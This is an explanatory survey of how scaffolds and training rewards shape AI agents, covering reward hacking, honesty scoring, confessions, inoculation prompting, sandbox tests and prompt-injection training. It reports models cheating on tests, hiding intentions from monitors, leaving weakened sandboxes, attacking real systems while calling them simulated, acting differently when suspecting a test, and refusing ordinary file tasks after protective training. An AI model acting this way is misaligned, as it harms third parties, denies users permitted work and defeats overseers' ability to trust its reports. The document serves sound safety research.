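Some parts of a scaffold supply information that no model can have in its weights. A model can't learn from training what another company's server returned a minute ago, or whether the button it has just programmed works. A better generator might one day test its own work as critically as Rajasekaran's evaluator did, but it would still need the browser. The evaluator had no comparable tool for sound when it tested the music program. Claude can't hear, so the feedback was less useful for judging how the music sounded.

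A record of the work is also hard to replace. Anthropic's service for running agents keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window. If the scaffold crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The agent can also look up details that a summary left out, so it doesn't have to rely on an earlier guess about which details would matter.

Extra information does not always improve the result. Sol passed all of Jain's tests without the additional specifications, presumably because the brief already contained enough information. Developers can only find out which information a model needs by removing some of it and rerunning the tasks.

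Osmani puts more faith in scaffolds in *Agent Harness Engineering*, arguing that they largely account for the gap between what models can do and what users see. Sol's rise from 38.3 to 100 on the ARC games supports this view, but Fable 5.2's nearly identical scores in Ramp's two scaffolds do not. He advises developers to turn every mistake an agent makes into a lasting rule or an automatic check. For example, if an agent disables a test and someone accidentally accepts the change, the developer adds a rule to the agent's instructions and a program that searches future changes for disabled tests.

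The written rule against disabling tests lengthens the agent's instructions even if the next model never disables them. The program takes almost no effort to keep and catches the same mistake from any model. Developers who follow Osmani's advice therefore have good reason to retest the written rules with each new model, but much less reason to remove the automatic checks.

Restrictions on access may even become more important as models improve. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens out of reach of the code its agents write, partly because limiting a token's permissions relies on the model not finding a harmful use for what the token still allows.

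## Changing what training rewards

A scaffold can catch an agent's bad behaviours, but the model will still tend towards them on its next task. If training rewarded those behaviours, developers can try to change the rewards. They can fix loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work, grade how it reached a result, give credit for admitting that work is unfinished, and penalise confident mistakes. Researchers have tested several of these ideas, usually on small models. AI companies publish how often their largest models still misbehave, but they rarely publish which part of the training affected that rate.

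### What an exploitable task teaches

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They tested it on new tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written descriptions. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on short problems, but only slightly on larger code repairs. The cheating therefore carried over to new tasks, as Greenblatt's argument requires, but unevenly.

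The team also tested whether teaching a model good principles first would keep it from learning to cheat. They wrote a constitution of five rules, including never to game an evaluation, and taught it through documents, example answers and a reward for following it. The models still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during the later training did not reduce the cheating. Some protection lasted on tasks unlike these. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting phrases like "grateful", these models cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

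Repairing the tasks is therefore an obvious first step. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, but it also says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. A more capable model can presumably find gaps that the task's author missed.

### Grading the route as well as the result

A grader that checks only whether the tests pass can't distinguish a real repair from code that handles only the tested cases. Reading the agent's actions and reasoning as well gives it more evidence. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier research in which a monitor that read models' reasoning caught far more reward hacking in coding than one that read only their actions. But training the models against the monitor taught them to hide their intentions.

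Developers can avoid this by using the reasoning to find cheats and repair tasks, while leaving it out of the score. Khursheed and colleagues left it out when they taught models the constitution. Even so, monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheats than of the original model's after training on the exploitable tasks.

In a separate experiment, the team rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Afterwards, the models that had learned the constitution began 92% of their harmful answers by arguing that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. A grader that reads such arguments may accept them.

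An agent's actions are easier to verify than the quality of its work. If an agent reports that it ran every test, a log of its commands will show whether it did. But a log is much less help in judging whether a literature survey left out the most important studies.

### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such guesses persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that grading, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, including the software repair test SWE-bench.

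Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability *c* of being right expects

*c* − (1−*c*) × *t*/(1−*t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) An agent that is 90% sure its repair works expects 0.6 points for declaring it finished. An agent that is only 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

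Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few extra tests for honesty won't matter much if all the prominent ones reward guessing. They argue from incentives and did not train a model this way.

*Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained models with a related rule. The model gives a confidence *q* with each answer, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and *q*. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence earns −0.45 on average, while stating 20% earns 0.04. In general, if an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model earns the most by stating *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². The model therefore earns more both by stating its chances accurately and by being right more often. This reward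 improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often make calibration worse.

Anthropic reports that its recent model Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither has access to sources. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The scoring rule matters because a test that counted only correct answers would show an improvement.

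### The price of an honest verdict

These scoring rules assume that the grader knows the right answer. In software, a test can prove a program faulty but usually can't prove it correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what training does when the reward can check only one of two verdicts.

In their main coding example, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns *r* points if the input works. If it says "correct", it earns *b* points without any check. Let *p* be the chance that the model's proposed input works. On a faulty program, looking for the bug pays better than a false "correct" only if

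*p* × *r* > *b*

One coding model found an input that exposed the bug in 73.5% of its attempts. If a proven bug and a false verdict of "correct" earn the same reward, training favours the false verdict, even though the model can usually find the bug. To reverse this, the reward for a proven bug must be more than 1.36 times as large.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on both sides of this threshold, using code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above it collapsed, meaning that the model ended up giving the honest verdict 20% of the time or less, but most runs well below it did. Just below the threshold, some models recovered because their attempts improved quickly enough to make honesty rewarding. When they instead rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate, improvement brought no extra reward and every run below the threshold collapsed.

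The order of training mattered too. On one set of logic puzzles, models whose reward for honest verdicts was just below the threshold from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. Models that started with a generous reward, which was then cut to the same level, stayed at least 67% honest.

But rewarding the honest verdict too much also did harm. At three times the break-even level, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A reviewer agent with similar error rates would wrongly flag about half of the good work it reviewed.

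Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" carries a similar risk. The mathematics model was right 70% of the time when it answered. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns more than about 0.7, the model scores better on average by not trying. In runs that gave too much credit for "I don't know", it answered at most 20% of the problems. Developers who reward agents for admitting unfinished work could likewise teach them to give up on work they could have finished.

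Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of a model that training had made dishonest on logic puzzles. A simple statistical test, fitted to that activity before the training, could still identify the correct verdict afterward. This is unusually clear evidence that the dishonesty came from a learned tendency rather than a missing ability. However, the models were small and each task offered only two kinds of answer, so the exact thresholds may not apply to long jobs.

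### A separate reward for confessing

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward honesty separately from success. After giving its answer, the model writes a "confession" that reports whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

Suppose an agent special-cases a test and earns 1 point because the grader doesn't notice. If one reward covered both the task and the confession, the agent would lose that point by admitting the trick. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and can earn another for the admission. If the grader catches only one false denial in ten, a denial earns 0.9 points on average, less than the 1 point for an admission that the grader accepts. So even a weak grader can make honesty the better choice here, as long as it rejects false denials more often than true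 admissions.

The model still earns the point when it cheats, so this reward makes cheating visible but doesn't remove the incentive. A scaffold can then send the work back, or a developer can fix the task.

Many models often don't disclose problems they notice. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

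A confession is less useful if the model doesn't recognise the fault or adjusts its account to the audience. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about an incident in which it had attacked real computer systems. It was more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Permission to cheat during training

Developers won't find every exploitable task, so some try to limit what a model learns from cheating. They are partly worried about emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave elsewhere. For example, a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

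Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable. In one such prompt, from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), developers ask the model to "please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" because this helps them test their tasks. A model that then cheats is following instructions. Developers hope that training will link cheating to that permission instead of making the model more willing to break rules in general. They leave the statement out when people use the model.

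Anthropic studied this method in its production training in November 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment there.

The method can also largely limit cheating to when the prompt is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models had to reach a number by arithmetic but could tamper with the test instead. They cheated in nearly every training attempt with an inoculation prompt, and hardly at all after the researchers removed it. But a model that cheats in nearly every attempt gets almost no practice at doing the task honestly, so a developer who wants better work still needs to fix the task.

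Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the bad behaviour had really gone. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, which can lead a model to take on his persona. When asked its name, the model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models almost never did. But when the team restored the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some of the models also called themselves Hitler under a prompt that told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

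This may be a problem for agents, because a ban on cheating can closely resemble the training text that allowed it, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this with reward hacking. They also found smaller effects when training was closer to what AI companies do. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. After it trained on its own false answers, the rate was 11.6%, and neither harmless nor opposite prompts triggered any.

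Ordinary follow-up training can also hide a problem. Dubiński and colleagues took a model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then did almost perfectly on standard questions. On prompts that resembled the insecure-code training, about 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate on standard questions.

Two later methods try to build on inoculation. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable doesn't give the same protection as a prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training task with a description of how the grader evaluates it. The model is meant to learn how its behaviour should change as evaluation gets stricter, so that developers can later ask for behaviour suited to stronger oversight than they could provide in training.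 Its two experiments were small and showed only that such labels can steer a model.

### What remains after training

Figures for Anthropic's models show both large improvements and failures that persist:

| Behaviour tested | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
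| Severely harmful action in a simulated security exercise | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Using credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The figures on impossible problems come from *Reward Hacking*, the digest of the Mythos Preview system card, and those on the sandbox come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). A sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate an agent, and Anthropic deliberately weakened this one to see whether models would leave it. The violation rate fell by about 92% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but a rate of 3.1% would still mean a 79% chance of at least one violation over 50 independent opportunities.

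None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a training method, because successive models differ in size, data, tasks and rewards, and the newer ones are also more capable. A lower rate shows that the newer model behaves better on the test, but any of these differences could be the cause.

Anthropic came closer to identifying a cause when it investigated the real incident involving Mythos 5. During a security exercise, the model was supposed to attack a simulated machine without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its reasoning described the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

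Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Some training runs contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common as they went on, so the tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly. This is evidence that not every bad habit comes from a badly scored task. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is more direct evidence for a particular change in training than a comparison between two releases can provide.

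The same model's results can also differ between similar tests. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86%, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. But Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of Ghosh's 60 impossible problems. Part of the difference may be that Ozer and Nti's tasks were very simple and their prompt told agents to follow the specification. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, no model cheated in 280 attempts. Some of the high rates may therefore come from confusion about what the user wanted.

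### When a model suspects a test

The sandbox figure is also less reassuring because, in Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The published 3.1% is compatible with very different behaviour in real use. Suppose the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, so that all the violations came from the other runs. If it was suspicious in half the runs, its violation rate in the rest would be 6.2%. If it was suspicious in 90%, the rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below Mythos 5's 39%. These shares are invented, and suspicion may have changed the model's behaviour much less than this assumes.

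A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, because it may think that nobody will be harmed. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may overstate what they would do on the real internet.

A developer can't simply dismiss such actions. Mythos 5 also claimed to be in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous.

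Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

### Training that damaged ordinary work

A change in training can reduce one failure and cause another. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examined training meant to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. It compared small models with and without this training on 97 multi-step jobs in office work, banking, travel and messaging.

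The study covered three methods. StruQ marks off instructions from other text and trains a model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign trains a model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. Meta SecAlign, Meta's version of SecAlign, gives outside material its own role in the conversation.

| Model | Protective training | Valid first action (%) | Jobs completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
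| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

Many of the models failed before they had read any outside material. When a user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, the SecAlign version of Llama replied that it had no access to files, although the scaffold had given it a file-access tool. The scaffold prompted it to try again, but it kept refusing until it ran out of steps. The original model finished the task in two steps.

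Li and Zhao think that the protective training taught models to react to surface features, such as particular words, rather than to recognise attacks. The results partly support this. StruQ and SecAlign made Llama refuse some harmless technical text, and it refused fewer difficult attacks than before. But some of those attacks were direct requests with a fictional excuse, not the hidden instructions that these methods are meant to stop.

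The damage also depended heavily on the method and the model. With StruQ, Llama usually got its first action wrong but recovered often enough to complete 80% of the jobs, while Mistral rarely recovered. Meta SecAlign seems to have done almost no harm, but Li and Zhao compared its completion rate with that of an older Llama model, which could hide some of the harm. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better. Standard tests of a single response would have missed most of this damage, so a developer who changes the rewards needs to rerun ordinary long tasks as well as the tests of the failure being fixed.

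### How far a penalty can make up for a weak grader

Developers might hope to compensate for a grader that misses most fakes by punishing the few it catches more severely. In the earlier example, where a successful fake earned 1 point and an honest admission of failure 0, a penalty of 1 point worked only if the grader caught more than half of the fakes. With a penalty of *m* points and a probability *d* of being caught, faking pays less than admitting failure only if

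*m* > (1−*d*)/*d*

If the grader catches one fake in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 points. With a penalty of 10, a fake loses 0.1 points on average, so the model scores higher by admitting that it failed.

But the same penalty applies to finished work that the grader wrongly flags as fake. If the grader does this to 2% of finished work, such work still earns 0.78 points on average, but at 10% it loses 0.1 points, exactly as much as a fake. The model would then do best to report every task as unfinished. A severe penalty can work only if the grader flags finished work much less often than it catches fakes.

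Training can also undo the balance by favouring the fakes that pass. If fakes improve until the grader catches only one in twenty, a fake scores 0.45 points on average despite the penalty of 10, so training rewards cheating again. The developer then needs a better grader or an even larger penalty, and a larger penalty does more harm when the grader wrongly flags honest work.

For short coding tasks, developers can build better graders by adding hidden tests or requiring an input that proves a bug exists. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs in their logic puzzles, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout. A literature survey or a research plan has no such proof. A person or a model has to judge whether it is complete and sound, and a model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote it.

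## Training models for long tasks and for their scaffolds

Developers can combine a better scaffold with better training by training a model inside the scaffold it will use. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scaffold only helps if the model can use it well. For instance, a model that has never practised dividing a task may not make good use of sub-agents. Training within the scaffold gives the model that practice, but a grader still has to score the results.

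### Scoring whole runs

For an agent, one training attempt is a whole run, which may contain dozens of tool calls. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Agrawal and colleagues compared with their prompt-writing system, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times from the start.
2. A grader gives each run a single score, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
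3. The training program compares each run with the group and calculates its advantage:

   advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

4. The program changes the weights so that everything the agent wrote in an above-average run becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in a below-average run becomes less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

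If two of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful run then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failed run about −0.6. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### One score for thirty steps

It is hard to tell from a final score which step went wrong. Suppose a job takes 30 steps, the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. About 40% of runs will succeed. A failed run contains 1.5 wrong steps on average, but training on the final score makes all 30 steps less likely, including an average of more than 28 that were right.

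The method can still work because a right step leads to success about 41% of the time and a wrong one never does, so over many runs the right steps earn more reward. But the signal is weak, and it becomes less clear when agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that deletes a file, restores it and finishes the job is rewarded for the deletion too. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

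One remedy is to compare actions taken in the same situation. In a household simulation, several runs may reach the same closed fridge. If the runs that opened it scored higher than those that walked away, the training program can credit that particular action. A method called GiGPO does this. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, compared it with prompting and plain GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

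| Method | Household tasks solved (%) | Shopping tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Prompts to reflect on failures | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| Role-Agent | 90.9 | 71.9 |

The Role-Agent method also gives more credit to successful actions whose consequences the model predicted correctly. It sorts failed runs by type of mistake and adds tasks that led to similar mistakes.

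The gap between prompting and training is very large here, but the trained models had practised in these two environments, so the results don't show how well they would do elsewhere. GiGPO also relies on situations recurring, which happens often in a simulation with short, standardised descriptions but much less often in open-ended work.

### Errors that breed errors

In the running-totals experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that saw earlier errors made more new ones. Poor planning or missing knowledge couldn't explain this, because the models had the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the table of numbers), and only had to carry out the plan. They looked up single numbers and added pairs almost perfectly, and went wrong only when they had to keep a total over many turns.

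Accuracy fell because of errors in the record, not only because of its length. Very large models that didn't reason before answering were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was error-free, but planted errors lowered their accuracy, and larger models were no less vulnerable than smaller ones. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

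Inference-time measures had mixed results. Prompting models to recheck the total helped some at first but filled their context windows sooner, and others made new errors while checking. Voting among several answers barely helped. Removing older turns worked much better, but only because this task never requires more than the latest total.

Reasoning models stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But their context also excluded their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, so training may not fully explain the result.

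Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar downward spirals in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, and found them in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on the household simulation. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear whether an earlier error caused a later one or the task was hard throughout.

### Teaching a model to correct itself

The early case for training models to fix their mistakes comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method called SCoRe. Without this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after it was asked to correct any error in its answer. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

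Training the model to imitate successful corrections hardly helped. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. Many models also learned not to change their first answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem, because a model can score just as well in training by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

SCoRe gets round this in two stages. It first trains the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model has real mistakes to practise on. It then trains both answers together, with a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

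*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With *α* = 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3 points, repeating a right one earns 1, and changing a right one to a wrong one loses 2.

After this training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on its first attempt and 64.4% after correction. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.4% of the problems, but training raised the share it fixed only from 4.6% to 5.8%. So in mathematics, the model mostly learned to answer better the first time and to leave right answers alone. On a programming test, a different Gemini model learned to fix more, and its score rose from 52.4% on the first answer to 64.6% on the second.

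The bonus could in principle teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. With *α* = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points, while two right answers earn 2. First answers in mathematics showed no sign of this, since 60.0% were correct with or without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, on short problems with known answers.

The problem is harder for agents, because a wrong command can change files that later steps depend on. Like SCoRe, *ReTerm* (2026) has models practise on their own mistakes, training agents that work in a computer terminal to recover from failures they produced. But partial recovery may help little. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that fully recovered from their errors completed more tasks, while those that partly recovered did about as badly as those that didn't recover at all.

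### Better recovery without more care

Whole-run training can improve recovery even without a special bonus. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a small model into identical situations before and after GRPO and compared its next actions. The tasks were multi-turn coding and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

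The trained model chose the better action in only 47% of the coding situations and 43% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, these shares rose to 67% and 66%. Starting after such a mistake, the trained model finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained one. But its advantage shrank when it had few turns left, and on some tasks the advantage disappeared or reversed.

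This is useful when mistakes are reversible, but much less so when an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment, as one of Rahman and colleagues' agents did. Training can raise an agent's success rate without making it more careful at each step, so developers who let an agent work on irreplaceable data need to measure its success rate and its carefulness separately.

Scoring every step largely fixed this in FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the best move. But on a tool-use test where the best move can't be calculated, GiGPO, which also scores steps, did about as well as plain GRPO when few turns were allowed. Zhu and colleagues had more success varying the number of turns allowed during training, which improved results at every limit they tested and reduced the loss of quality in individual steps.

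### Agents that finish but still fail

A study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), applied training and longer context to the same failures. Its tasks require an agent to collect several facts from different web pages and combine them into a list or table. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter web agent with GRPO and found three recurring failures:

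- In a search loop, the agent repeats nearly the same search without learning anything new. One agent kept looking for a journal's "editorial board" although it had already found the relevant people under other titles.
- In an early stop, the agent answers with much of the work undone. Asked for every Angry Birds series from a certain period, agents found two of the seven required items and stopped with most of their turns unused.
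- In a synthesis collapse, the agent finds the right facts but garbles them in its answer. One agent found the separate deadlines for a conference's tracks, then gave all eight tracks the same date.

The researchers tested the agents on 150 tasks, with room for either 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text:

| Agent | Gave an answer (%) | Fully correct (%) | Search loops | Early stops | Synthesis collapses |
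|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, 16,000 tokens | 50.7 | 22.0 | 36 | 16 | 8 |
| After GRPO, 16,000 tokens | 88.7 | 31.3 | 42 | 34 | 20 |
| After GRPO, 64,000 tokens | 93.3 | 27.3 | 45 | 42 | 21 |

The last three columns count the runs with each failure. GRPO raised the completion rate by 38 points but the share of fully correct answers by only 9. Early stops more than doubled, partly because the agent now gave incomplete answers where it used to give none. Training on tasks that were mostly constructed automatically raised completion further, to 96.0%. On the 50 test questions that people had checked, that agent gave 46 answers, and seven were fully correct.

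The reward helps explain the early stops. Agents could earn up to 1 point for correctness, 0.3 for the right format and 0.5 for productive use of tools, so a completely wrong answer could still score 0.8. The Angry Birds answers scored 1.58 out of 1.8, so further searching could have gained at most 0.22 points.

Longer context helped with one search loop, because the agent could still see what it had found earlier, but it didn't make loops rarer overall. The researchers argue, but didn't test, that parallel sub-agents would reduce both loops and early stops. With one sub-agent for each year or item, searches wouldn't interfere with each other, and the orchestrator could see which parts were missing. Even if this works, an agent would still have to combine the results, so the synthesis collapse would remain. For that, they propose a final check that ties each entry in the answer to its evidence.

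### Training an orchestrator

When agents haven't been trained to work as a team, poor coordination often cancels out the gains from using several of them. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training an orchestrator to decide when to split a task and what to give each sub-agent. Moonshot kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. If it had trained the orchestrator and sub-agents at the same time, it couldn't have told from a wrong final answer whether the orchestrator had given poor instructions or a sub-agent had done poor work.

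The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = quality of the result + *λ*₁ × use of sub-agents + *λ*₂ × subtasks finished

Without a reward for using sub-agents, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself instead of learning to delegate. With only that reward, it started many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, which is a form of reward hacking. The reward for finished subtasks discouraged this. Moonshot gradually reduced both *λ* values to zero, until the reward depended only on the result.

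On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with its swarm of sub-agents. But a single agent that discarded old material when its context window filled up scored 74.9%, so a simple scaffold change produced most of the gain. The report doesn't include an untrained orchestrator for comparison, so its results don't show how much the training contributed.

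*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for another model, Ling-3-Flash. Before training, sub-agents lowered its BrowseComp score from 59.0% to 58.0%. After training, they raised it from 66.5% to 73.5%. Three larger models that the team hadn't trained also gained 6 to 9 points from sub-agents, though their makers may already have trained them to delegate.

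The researchers trained the orchestrator and sub-agents together, as one set of weights in different roles. They gave separate credit for each sub-agent's report, which another model rated as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report earned no penalty when the team failed, and a harmful one earned no credit when the team succeeded. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had learned from example runs. The team compared several ways of continuing from there:

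| Further training | Correct (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both, same credit for all | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both, credit for each report | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

Giving every agent the same credit during reinforcement learning made the reports worse, as the credit assignment problem would suggest. Giving each agent separate credit improved the reports and shortened the work by 39%. Training on example runs had already raised the model's accuracy on this test from 58.0% to 72.5%, and reinforcement learning with separate credit added only one more point.

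Other designs assign credit differently. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator with credit for each milestone in a plan. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives separate rewards to the agent that searches and the agent that writes the answer, so that neither is penalized for the other's failure.

### Training a reviewer

Vasudev and colleagues trained a reviewer to predict whether a run would succeed. Its predictions were accurate, but it still lowered success rates because it hadn't learned whether interrupting a run would help.

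A better reward would measure the difference the reviewer makes. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes search sub-agents that are rewarded for how much more accurate a fixed main agent becomes with their documents than with those from an ordinary search. A reviewer's reward could likewise be the score of the reviewed work minus the score of the same work without review, so useful corrections would raise the reward and harmful interruptions would lower it. SCoRe's bonus applies a similar rule to a model that reviews its own answers.

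S²R, one of SCoRe's successors, trains checking and correcting as separate skills, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Wu and colleagues use one reviewer to check each sub-agent's report and another to check the final answer. Both reviewers have the same weights as the agents they review, so they may have the same blind spots. The training formula also has no separate reward for accurate reviews, and the published comparisons don't show how much the reviewers help.

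### Moving to another scaffold

A model trained in one scaffold may learn habits that work only there. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that came to rely on the training scaffold's cues for when to reflect and when to stop, and planned poorly without them. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of software tasks in the scaffold used in training, but only 19.0% to 28.0% in another.

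The loss isn't always this severe. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in one scaffold also improved in two others, by 3.3 and 4.6 points. Training in all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points.

Bai and colleagues tested scaffold variety more systematically. They made three versions each of the system prompt, the tools, the feedback, the handling of context and the workflow, which gives 243 possible scaffolds. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often. They tested the models in Claude Code, which none of the models had used in training. Averaged over three benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.5% before training, 28.6% after GRPO in one scaffold and 37.2% after GRPO in all 18.

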